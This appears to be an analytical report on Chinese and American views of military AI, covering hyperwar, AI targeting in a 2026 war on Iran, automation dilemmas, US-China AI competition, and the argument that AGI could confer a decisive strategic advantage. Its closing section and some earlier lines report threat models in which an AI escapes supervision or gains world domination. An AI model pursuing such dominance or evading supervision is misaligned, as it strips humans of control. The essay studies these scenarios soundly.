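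The fear of losing control of AI persists, but it now concerns autonomous weapons. Xie Siqiang (2026) of AMS wrote in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* ("Steering AI Towards Good and Building a Shared Security Barrier") that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict, and that technology must stay under human control. Xie was writing for the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference, where the message also serves Chinese diplomacy. An AI that nobody can supervise is a much larger problem than a drone that attacks the wrong ship, and rules written for drones would not necessarily work on it.

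Civilian scholars have also written about AI and nuclear weapons, again discussing AI in general rather than AGI. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The Trend Towards AI in US Military Strategy and Its Impact"), argue that AI weakens nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and its use is hard to trace, and a state cannot threaten to punish an unidentified attacker. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) agree with Rong and Hu about the temptation to strike first. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of AI in US Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability"), they warn that American military AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They want China to respond by strengthening its own AI forces, which could worsen the arms race they describe, while working for international rules and cooperation with Washington.

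Zhao, who is from outside the military, gives the most radical advice on AGI. Zhao doubts that AI would exterminate people, because it would lose its richest source of ideas and be bored to death, and thinks it more likely that people would have nothing left to do and lose their future. Zhao therefore recommends developing specialised AI but no general AI, and keeping people as leaders and decision-makers. The PLA's website reprinted the interview from the civilian newspaper Guangming Daily in October 2026. The reprint is hardly an endorsement, but it gave PLA readers access to advice that contradicts Rong and Hu, who had told them to embrace general AI boldly.

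## Whether war will outrun human decision: hyperwar and the evidence on tempo

American writers have also predicted wars too fast for people to direct. Their best-known name for such a war is hyperwar, which John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, popularised in their July 2017 article "On Hyperwar". The wars of 2025 and 2026 partly support this prediction. AI has made armies much faster at finding targets, but the wars themselves have remained slow.

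### Three American versions

Husain and Allen explain in a later book that "hyperwar" referred in the Second World War to fighting in many theatres at once. They redefine it as a conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People tire and have limited attention, while an army can cheaply copy software to get as many decision-makers as it wants. Software could also direct a large group of sensors and weapons at once. A small force might gather where the enemy is weak, strike, and scatter before enemy reinforcements arrived.

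In this kind of war, commanders give broad instructions and machines make thousands of smaller decisions. Husain was more cautious in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He expected people to keep deciding whether to start a war, and thought that firing a weapon might still need a person's approval for the foreseeable future, particularly in minor conflicts. But both men want the United States to gain this capability first. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain argue that American speed would force opponents to shorten their own decision loops until they suffered a "moral collapse".

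Paul Scharre makes a similar forecast without the enthusiasm. He worries that people might choose to start a war and then be unable to limit or end it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, he compared the future commander to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the plan but cannot intervene in the play. He thought it might take several decades for command to change in this way.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Marine Corps University Press, Ben Zweibelson (2026) predicts that within a decade AI will be so much more intelligent than people that they cannot follow what it is doing. Zweibelson calls this AGI, though it fits the usual definition of superintelligence. Such a machine would wage "phantasmal war", which attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. In one scenario, China threatens to seize Taiwan in 2030, and almost overnight 80 percent of the Taiwanese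 stop wanting to resist. The exceptions are mostly people who rarely use social media or computers. Zweibelson fears such a war but still wants the United States and its allies to build AGI before China does.

| | What drives the change | What commanders do | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Hanghui (2016) | AI and closer integration of people and machines speed up combat | Give up most decisions, probably keeping ultimate authority | No verdict in the passages that Kania and Scharre relay |
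| Allen and Husain (2017) | Automated decisions and perfectly coordinated action | Set broad aims | Welcome it, if the United States leads |
| Scharre | Competition in speed, and swarms too large for people to coordinate | Direct from the sidelines, and may lose control of escalation | Fears it |
| Zweibelson (2026) | A machine far more intelligent than people | May not notice that they have lost | Fears it, but wants to win the race |

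### Who borrowed from whom

Chen's article appeared 16 months before "On Hyperwar", so Chen cannot have taken the idea from it. Allen and Husain probably did not take it from Chen either. Husain said in August 2017 that they had been discussing hyperwar for a few years, possibly since before Chen's article, and he brought up China only to mention its new national AI plan. The general idea had also been in circulation since at least 2001, when Thomas Adams, a retired American officer, argued in the US Army journal *Parameters* that future weapons would be too fast and too numerous for people to direct.

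Kania knew both versions in 2017 and kept them apart, listing "On Hyperwar" only among general works on robots and AI in war.

Scharre took his use of "singularity" from Chen. He credits Chinese scholars with the idea and quotes Chen's sentence that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". He may well have found it through Kania's report, for which he wrote the preface. Zweibelson builds mainly on Nick Bostrom and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who write about superintelligence rather than the pace of combat.

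### Speed and intelligence

Some of the drama in all of these writers' work comes from the technological singularity, when machines start to design better machines. That is a claim about intelligence, while the battlefield singularity depends only on the time a person needs to make a decision (*H*) and the time before the decision becomes useless (*D*). For any task in which *D* is shorter than *H*, only a machine could decide in time.

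A simple sensor can set off a car's airbag faster than any driver could decide to, whereas a superintelligent machine could plan a months-long blockade with a person approving every step.

Hyperwar and Zweibelson's phantasmal war would therefore need different remedies. If two navies agreed to keep their missiles far enough apart to give each side ten more minutes of warning, their officers could take back some decisions from machines. The extra time would not help against Zweibelson's AGI, because people would still not understand what it was doing.

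### Where machines already set the pace

In missile defence, *D* has been shorter than *H* for decades. Scharre points out that countries have had automated defences since at least the 1980s. The crew of an American warship can switch on a mode in which the ship detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Armed forces have rarely used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents. American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

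Electronic warfare is faster still. A jammer that responds to a radar pulse has to do so within millionths of a second, so people can only choose the jamming method beforehand and decide when to switch the jammer on.

Cyber operations are a mixed case. Malicious software can spread between computers without further orders, but in the past people had to adapt it. In the interview extracts published by Rodriguez, Scharre gives the example of Conficker, a worm that infected computers around the world. It spread at machine speed, but people designed each of its several variants, so it evolved only at human speed. In 2025 Scharre thought language models were not yet good enough at software engineering to change this, but they have since improved a great deal.

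Physical movement is much slower. A ship travelling 6,000 nautical miles at 20 knots needs twelve and a half days, however quickly its captain decides to leave.

Robots don't need food or field hospitals, and Husain and Allen expect them to make supply simpler because they need only energy and ammunition. But ammunition is heavy, and a faster war uses it up sooner. A warship with 60 interceptors that fires one every five seconds will run out in five minutes. It then usually has to return to port to reload, which takes days.

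### Ukraine

In Ukraine, faster strikes seem to have slowed the war. Scharre said in October 2025 that both sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, mostly remotely controlled and not working together as swarms. Soldiers told him that nobody could gather a force for an assault any more, because the enemy's drones would see it and the defenders would prepare. This was one reason the front hardly moved.

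A shorter kill chain can therefore make each engagement faster while the campaign slows down, because when both sides can find and hit whatever moves, it may make sense to stay still. The OODA argument tends to leave this out because it treats speed as an advantage for the faster side.

Speed can still matter a great deal when only one side has it. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre gives the example of the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, when bombing had disrupted Iraqi command. He describes the aim as keeping an opponent responding to what happened six hours ago. American staffs managed this long before modern AI, which suggests that an army can outpace its enemy without having to act faster than humans can think.

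### The air war against Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test of AI targeting so far. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, replacing the eight or nine systems commanders had consulted before. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

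According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

The most detailed comparison comes from Palantir, which has an interest in making the gain look large. According to an opinion article in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting a thousand sites for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent in two weeks. On these figures, the labour fell by a factor of between 650 and 1,300, and the elapsed time by a factor of 13. AI mostly helped with the volume of work, and two weeks still gives a person plenty of time to decide.

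The pace of the strikes also fell after the first day. The figures below combine the official totals from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), and Klare's article. They are approximate because officials sometimes counted strikes and sometimes targets.

| Period | Strikes or targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
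| Days 2 to 11 | 4,500 | 450 |
| Days 12 to 38 | 7,500 | 280 |

Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, about fifteen times the average number the Americans struck. If AI had been the limit, the pace of strikes should therefore have held up or risen. The true gap may be smaller, because processing a target is not the same as approving it. But something other than finding targets was probably holding the campaign back. It could have been the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time needed for approval, or a shortage of targets worth hitting, but public figures do not show which.

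Politics was slower than any of these. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pang Hongliang had imagined roughly this kind of direct blow to the enemy's will, though with a tiny drone instead of ordinary air strikes. Khamenei's son took over and the war went on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few tankers dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

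### The school at Minab

On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting data were about nine years out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a New York Times report that military investigators blamed human error, namely old coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

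Burak Oktenli, in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, blames the tempo, arguing that compressing the work into seconds removed the interval in which someone would have had to check the age of the data. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia, in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, attribute it to a lack of diligence, probably made worse by cuts to the military's work on preventing civilian harm. These explanations are compatible. Old data can cause a disaster even in a slow campaign, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but a rushed staff is less likely to catch the mistake.

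Neither explanation requires a battlefield singularity. The school was a fixed building, so *D* was not a matter of seconds. Suppose one analyst needs an hour to confirm that the data on a target are current. Then 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, and they could have checked the fixed ones before the war began. Once it began, the Americans had good reasons to strike quickly, since leaders hide and launchers move, but those reasons did not apply to checking a building beforehand.

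Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this danger. Minab suggests they were right to worry. But an army choosing to move faster than its people can check targets is different from a war being too fast for them to do so.

Oktenli prefers the model of Operation Midnight Hammer, the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs in about 25 minutes, but planners had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs well in advance, while they had time to think. Oktenli concedes that these were unusually easy targets and that armies cannot script most operations this way. He asks only that every system keep an identifiable point at which a person has authorised the strike and confirmed the data. Sheng,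 Liang and Song propose preset rules for autonomous weapons, which also move human judgement earlier. Such rules are riskier than a scripted strike because the people who write them have to anticipate situations instead of choosing particular targets.

### Why both sides might automate

Two armies may both remove people from the loop even if both would prefer to keep them. The 2020 essay in PLA Daily called this a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, each state either requires a person's approval for every strike or automates its strikes. Each cell gives the value of the result to State A, then to State B, and higher numbers are better.

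| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps approval (4 instead of 3) or automates (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both automate and get 1, although both would have had 3 if both had kept approval.

Much depends on the value of 4 for automating alone, which holds only if automated strikes work well. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Suppose such decisions cause enough friendly losses and unwanted escalation that automating alone is worth only 2.

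| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A automates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should keep human approval if it expects B to do so, and automate only if it expects B to automate. Mutual restraint becomes stable if each side trusts the other. Trust is difficult because the same drone can work with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, and neither side can see the other's software updates.

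The Iran war is weak evidence about these numbers. Faster targeting brought a large tactical advantage but no victory, so speed may be worth less than its advocates think. But Iran had no comparable system, and the Americans officially kept a person in the loop. The war therefore could not show what happens when an army that requires human approval fights an equal that has dropped the requirement.

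### How a fast war could stop

Scharre's main fear is a "flash war", named after the flash crashes in which trading programs react to one another and send prices plunging within minutes. Suppose two automated forces each answer any attack within two seconds, with 20 percent more force than they received. After a minute they have exchanged 30 responses, and the last is about 237 times as powerful as the first shot. If an operator could understand the situation and step in after 15 seconds, the last response would be less than four times as powerful as the first shot.

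This could happen in a cyber conflict, where an attack arrives almost instantly. It is less likely with missiles, which take minutes to arrive and soon run out, though even a few minutes of mistaken retaliation could start a larger war.

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. They work because the exchange has power over all the traders, but no one has such power over two armies at war. Each army could still build limits into its own systems, such as requiring a program to stop after ten attacks until an officer renews its authority. An enemy who learned of the limit could try to use up the ten attacks with decoys. A safer version would restrict only attacks on the enemy's territory and let the system keep shooting down incoming missiles.

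A pause helps only if someone can use it to decide well. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had minutes to judge whether a warning of five American missiles was real. He knew the warning system was new and thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have departed from its instructions in this way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models can reason about context and stakes. This is a fair objection, and a good model might have reached Petrov's conclusion, but nobody can test one on real surprise nuclear attacks because there have been none.

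Stopping the machines would not be enough to end a whole war. Scharre thinks that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". If so, two swarms could destroy each other in an afternoon and both governments could still be willing to fight.

### What would settle the dispute

A war would come close to settling the question if two equally strong armies had similar AI but only one required human approval for attacks. If the army without that requirement kept winning, and the other had to drop it to survive, Chen's forecast would look right. Exercises could provide much of the same evidence. An army could give two units the same weapons and software, make only one wait for approval, and see which does better in air defence, long-range strikes and campaign planning.

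A simpler measurement would be the share of each cycle spent waiting for a person. Suppose a strike takes 40 minutes from detection to impact, including two minutes for approval. Removing the person would save only 5 percent of the time, though approval's share would grow as the machines got faster. Modern command software probably records these times, but armies have little reason to publish them. If approval remained a small share of the delay outside missile defence, even as AI improved, that would be strong evidence that war is not outrunning human decision.

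## Whether AI lets China overtake the United States or widens the American lead

PLA writers formed many of their views on military AI by studying American programmes. They concluded that the PLA could fall a generation behind, but also that AI might be its best chance of getting ahead. Chinese commentators have found support for both conclusions in the American war against Iran.

### What the PLA saw in American programmes

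The Pentagon announced the Third Offset strategy in November 2014. In American strategy, an offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strengths, usually its numbers. The first offset was nuclear weapons, used to counter the large Soviet army of the 1950s. The second was precision weapons, stealth and information technology. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, so the Pentagon looked for a new advantage in AI, robots and closer teamwork between people and machines.

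The Americans meant the strategy as a response to their shrinking lead, and PLA researchers saw it as a plan to widen that lead again. Kania found that they tracked it closely and that the PLA feared a "technological surprise attack" if it did not keep pace. Kania also thought the PLA had adapted most of its terms for cooperation between people and machines from American writing, without always defining them clearly.

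PLA authors took a more practical interest in Deep Green, DARPA's planning software, which they studied as a model of how software could help headquarters staff think. A team under Liu Zhong at NUDT was developing a similar system, which Chinese reports called an "external brain" (外脑) for commanders. According to Kania, some units were reportedly testing a version by the end of 2015. As far as is publicly known, DARPA never fielded the complete Deep Green system, so the PLA was learning mostly from what the United States hoped to build.

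The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out objects in the footage, with a first algorithm in use in a war zone by the end of that year. Kania contrasted this narrow aim with the PLA's much broader agenda of bringing AI into the whole force, and thought the American approach might neglect long-term advances.

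Chinese military writers now describe Maven as a broad system. In 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US Military Uses Maven to Drive Its Intelligent Transformation"), a PLA Daily article of October 2026, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin trace its growth from an image-recognition tool into the targeting and planning system that the Americans used against Iran. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, and Zhang and Li regard this as the point when it stopped being a demonstration and became part of the basic equipment of American joint command.

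Shen Yujia and Bai Kexin (2026), two civilian scholars at Sichuan University, draw a different lesson. In *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* ("Deeply Used in the US-Iran Conflict, Is AI Changing War?"), they attribute Maven's speed to massed computing power rather than clever algorithms. They compare data to water, networks to pipes and computing power to the pump. If the pump is weak, the water stays in the pipes, however good the rest of the system is. They get some details wrong, crediting the AI company Anthropic with developing Maven, which is Palantir's system. But if they are right about the importance of computing power, China has a problem, because its AI companies lack computing power more than anything else.

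### Fear and hope

These programmes made PLA writers fear a "generational gap" (代差). The term suggests a difference so large that the weaker side's skill and numbers hardly help, as when an older fighter meets a stealth aircraft that its radar cannot see. In Kania's account, the PLA had already experienced one such gap when it failed to keep up with the information revolution of the previous decades, and it feared another with AI. It also measured itself mainly against the United States, so it could improve every year and still feel that it was falling behind.

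The same history also gave reason for hope, because if the Americans had won the last round by changing how wars were fought, China might win the next in the same way. Liu Guozhi, the general who favoured hybrid intelligence, expressed both the danger and the opportunity in a warning that Kania quotes: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Elsewhere, according to CSET, he called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" for overtaking.

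Kania calls the general approach "leapfrog development" (跨越发展). The PLA would look for an edge in technologies where the United States has no decisive lead yet, instead of following the American path of modernization step by step.

### Overtaking on the bend

Liu called this 弯道超车, literally "overtaking on a bend". The faster car stays in front on a straight road, but everyone has to slow down and steer on a bend, so a skilful driver in a slower car may get past. The bends are periods of technological change, when the leader's experience with the old technology counts for less.

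Kania translated the phrase, which refers to overtaking on a bend, as "change paradigms". This gives the general sense but drops the image of a race. Another Chinese expression, 换道超车 (overtaking by changing lanes), fits leapfrogging better, because a driver who changes lanes stops following the leader's path, as a country does when it invests in drone swarms instead of aircraft carriers. Overtaking on a bend keeps the driver on the same path and works only if the car in front slows down or makes a mistake.

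Another argument for leapfrogging is economic: a force with less invested in old systems has less to lose by replacing them. Suppose a new air-defence system is worth 100 to either of two armies, and switching to it costs 40. The richer army has an old system worth 80, so it would gain only 20 by switching, which is less than the cost, and it keeps what it has. The poorer army's old system is worth 30, so it would gain 70. It switches and ends up with the better air defence.

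But if the new system is worth 200, the rich army gains 120 and will switch too. The argument is therefore strongest for a technology only moderately better than the old one. Writers who expect AI to transform war completely have less reason to think the Americans will decline to adopt it.

Armies do not always decide rationally whether to adopt new technology, which strengthens the argument that China could leapfrog the United States. Pilots, for example, may resist aircraft that need no pilots. Kania expected some American resistance to AI that replaced human operators, because the American military had been slow to accept drones for similar reasons. But the PLA has its own pilots and tank officers, who may resist too. It now has the world's largest navy by number of ships and is still buying new tanks, so it has more to lose from change than it once did.

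The battleship race before the First World War shows how a new technology can help a challenger catch up, and how greater industrial capacity can keep the leader ahead. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much better than earlier battleships that it devalued Britain's own large fleet of them. This let Germany compete on more equal terms. But Britain had more shipyards, and in 1914 it still had considerably more of the new ships. In AI, the nearest equivalent to shipyards is probably computing power.

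China's favourite modern example of a leap comes from civilian life. Many shoppers there went straight from cash to paying by phone without ever owning a credit card, but this still required building a mobile network first.

### Why the American lead could grow

Many Chinese specialists have been less confident than Liu. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a 2020 CSET study, examined 58 journal articles written from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts generally thought American military AI was ahead of China's. They worried that it could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems to attack and leave China less time to respond. Their concerns included an AI-enabled American anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks.

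CSET found that the Chinese experts tended to overestimate American capabilities, so their belief that the United States was ahead is weaker evidence than it seems. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the Pentagon would buy. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. The experts also had a motive to exaggerate, since they often cited the American lead as a reason to spend more on Chinese military AI.

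They knew much more about their own difficulties. The articles described three main obstacles: too little usable data, too few people with the necessary technical knowledge and security clearances, and a shortage of the advanced chips needed to develop and run large neural networks. CSET advised Washington to make these shortages worse by restricting the PLA's access to all three. The leading country can slow its rival as well as advance faster itself, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China.

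CSET's later study of Chinese complaints suggests that the problems lasted. The American military also struggles with some of the problems that Chinese authors named, such as keeping communications open in a major war and making AI trustworthy. Others seemed more particular to the PLA, including poor sensors and weak standards for testing equipment. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, CSET also counted an author's recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA did not have it. This is reasonable, but a few of the recommendations probably concerned things that no army has.

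Many of the same authors still thought that AI gave China a unique chance to catch up with the United States or get ahead. This is consistent with believing that China was behind.

Leapfrogging is also difficult because AI depends on the two earlier stages it is supposed to let the PLA skip, and both were still incomplete in 2020. Major General Wang Kebin, who once directed the PLA's informatization department, divided the information revolution itself into three steps, which Kania lists as digitalization, networking and finally intelligentization. For example, software can combine readings from several radars only after each radar produces digital data and a network carries them.

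If ten radars cover a stretch of coast but only four can share data in a common format, even excellent software can use only those four. An opponent with mediocre software and ten connected radars may see more. Mechanization also matters, because an invasion of Taiwan would need ships to carry troops across the strait, and an algorithm cannot replace them.

A force can avoid part of this problem by building new units. A drone designed with modern data links needs no refitting, unlike a 20-year-old destroyer. Leapfrogging therefore looks more plausible for a new drone force than for the PLA as a whole.

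### Lessons from Iran

In the Iran war, Chinese writers saw American AI used throughout a large campaign for the first time. An April 2026 PLA Daily commentary called the war a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare, according to Liu Zhen, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The commentator wrote that AI had become part of the entire cycle of operations for the first time, and urged the PLA to adopt it faster. Chinese writers already feared falling behind, but their earlier evidence was a Pentagon strategy rather than a real war.

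Other Chinese observers were reassured. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that PLA scholars thought the war confirmed that China was already on the right track with intelligentized and systems-based warfare. China has not fought a war recently, so these scholars have to test their ideas on other countries' wars, and they have an obvious interest in finding those ideas correct. The side with better AI struck thousands of targets and still did not win, which could equally have made them doubt that AI is decisive.

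*150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Chinese analysts saw weaknesses in American military capabilities, Donald Trump's wartime leadership and the American alliance system. It suggests that Beijing may feel more confident as a result. These weaknesses bear on whether an American lead in AI would be enough to win a war, though they don't show that China has caught up in AI.

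Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin list several weaknesses in Maven. Its accuracy drops noticeably under heavy jamming, in built-up areas and against camouflage and decoys. It stores a great deal of classified data in one place, which makes it a tempting target. In intense fighting it may produce more information than commanders can take in. Its links to allied countries are fragile because those countries have their own data-sharing laws.

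The list points to a way for China to reduce the American lead without overtaking. Since the 1990s the PLA has developed what it calls 杀手锏, or "trump card" weapons, to attack weak points in American networks. Kania expected it to approach AI the same way. Suppose that in clear conditions American software finds 90 of every 100 missile launchers and Chinese software finds 70. If Chinese jammers and decoys cut the American figure to 50, the Americans would find fewer launchers than the Chinese despite having better software. Iran could do little of this, but China could do a lot of it near its own coast. The Americans could use jammers and decoys too.

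### Three months between models

The gap is easiest to measure in the general AI models that companies sell or give away. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the company's service.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he counted back from the release of its weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests.

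| Open-weight model | Country of developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the closed models with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind, so China led among models that anyone can download.

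The three-month figure depends partly on the date chosen. The lag was 53 days when Moonshot launched Kimi on 24 October and 64 days when it released the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different index, found that the best open models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

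Neither measure includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If an American company withholds its best model for six months and a Chinese company releases its best immediately, the true gap is much larger than the public one.

The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in time stays the same. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a model three months behind will be about twice as far behind in ability. A country that stays three months behind for years has kept pace with the leader but has not overtaken it.

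Chinese commentators disagree about whether China is catching up or falling further behind. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models, Did Kimi K3.1 Pro Save Face?"), describes the worry in China that autumn, when American companies released one leading model after another. Since late July, Chinese companies had released only fast, cheap versions and no flagship. Many people wondered whether the gap would widen again, since Chinese companies had less money and computing power.

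American companies accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. She Zongming replies that Kimi kept improving after the Americans strengthened their defences against this, and Moonshot credits its own technical innovations for the progress of the earlier Kimi K3. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation alone, but it does not show how much distillation helped. She Zongming also argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but not leapfrog the leader, because the follower needs a better model to imitate.

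### From a model to an army

A three-month gap between models is a poor measure of the gap between two armies, because an army takes far longer than three months to put a model to use. It has to install the model on secure networks, connect it to sensors and weapons, test it, and train the people who will rely on it. Project Maven took nine years to become a permanent programme.

Suppose the United States has a new model today and China has an equally good one three months from now. If the American military needs 36 months to bring its model into service and the PLA needs 24, the PLA will have its model in use nine months before the Americans. If those times are reversed, the Americans will be 15 months ahead. Either way, the speed of adoption matters much more than the lag between models.

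Kania argued in 2017 that China might be faster because of military-civil fusion (军民融合), the policy of making civilian research and companies serve the military as well. American companies can refuse military demands. Shen and Bai cite Anthropic, which would not give the Pentagon unlimited use of its technology, and which the government then listed as a supply-chain risk. But they add that one company's departure does not stop the military use of AI, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven others. Even with fusion, the PLA still tended to buy from state defence companies when Kania wrote, and private ones found it hard to meet its standards.

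The Pentagon can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, as easily as the PLA can, but the PLA cannot simply install the best American models on its own secure computers. The gap between the models available to the two militaries may therefore be wider than the gap between the two countries' companies. This gap matters less for weapons that use small, specialised software. A drone that recognises tanks needs a good camera, a cheap chip and software trained on many pictures of tanks, and a large language model adds little.

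Ukraine shows that an army can fight effectively with AI without a leading AI company behind it. In *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI Reshapes the Command Support System of Modern War"), Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of NDU describe Ukraine's Delta system, which combines reports from drones, satellites and public sources into one picture. They cite a report that in a 2025 NATO exercise, a team of ten Ukrainian drone operators used Delta to defeat two NATO infantry battalions in simulated combat. Some NATO countries have much stronger AI industries than Ukraine, but the Ukrainians had years of recent practice and strong reasons to drop methods that did not work.

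This is probably the best recent evidence for leapfrogging in war, though it comes from one exercise. The PLA can take only limited encouragement from it, because the Ukrainians' main advantage was combat experience, which the PLA lacks. If intelligence superiority depends on how well people and software work together, as some PLA writers believe, a better model would not make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

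### What a real leap would look like

To leapfrog the United States, the PLA would have to do something important in war that American forces could not yet do, and do it with a new kind of force, not a better version of an American one. A Chinese copy of Maven that worked as well as the original would only let the PLA catch up. Jammers that made Maven useless would be a valuable offset, but the PLA would still be responding to an American invention.

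A stronger sign would be a large drone force that found and sank moving ships in realistic exercises, under heavy jamming and against opposing officers who were free to break the rules, while comparable American units kept failing at the same task. China's lead would still be temporary if the United States could copy the force within a year or two. Most of this would be hard for outsiders to observe, since armies hide their best results and sometimes stage the ones they show.

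It is easier to see who is imitating whom. In the 2010s PLA officers studied the Third Offset and Deep Green and borrowed American terms. If China had leapt ahead, American officers would be reorganising their units on Chinese lines and arguing over how to translate Chinese concepts. In October 2026 PLA Daily was still explaining Maven to its readers, and Li and Ji ended their survey of American, Israeli, Ukrainian, European and Japanese systems by urging the PLA to keep up with the trend. This suggests that the PLA still sees itself as a follower, though the newspaper can discuss foreign systems much more freely than secret Chinese ones.

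## Whether AGI would give one state decisive power: Western claims and Chinese responses

In December 2026 the best American AI models were about three months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lead that small would not normally give one nuclear power a decisive advantage over another. Some Western writers think it could if the leading country reached AGI first, because that country might then pull so far ahead that no rival could resist it, even with nuclear weapons. Chinese scholars disagree with these writers, and with one another, about most steps of this argument.

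### How a small lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. That actor could be a state, a company or the AI itself. The idea is a large part of why people describe AI development as a race, though the Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026) questions that description.

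The argument has four steps.

1. AI speeds up AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a company with AGI could run the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers. They might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
2. A small lead grows. The first laboratory to automate its research improves faster than rivals that still depend on people. Bostrom thought that if this phase lasted only days or weeks, even a project a few months behind would probably never catch up.
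3. The leader turns its AI into weapons or defences that cancel its rivals' forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write of AI-designed "superweapons" and of one state gaining a "strategic monopoly".
4. Nuclear deterrence fails, because the leader can find the rival's nuclear weapons, disable them or shoot them down. Aschenbrenner imagined sensors that locate every submarine and mobile launcher, and millions of drones the size of mice that slip in to sabotage them.

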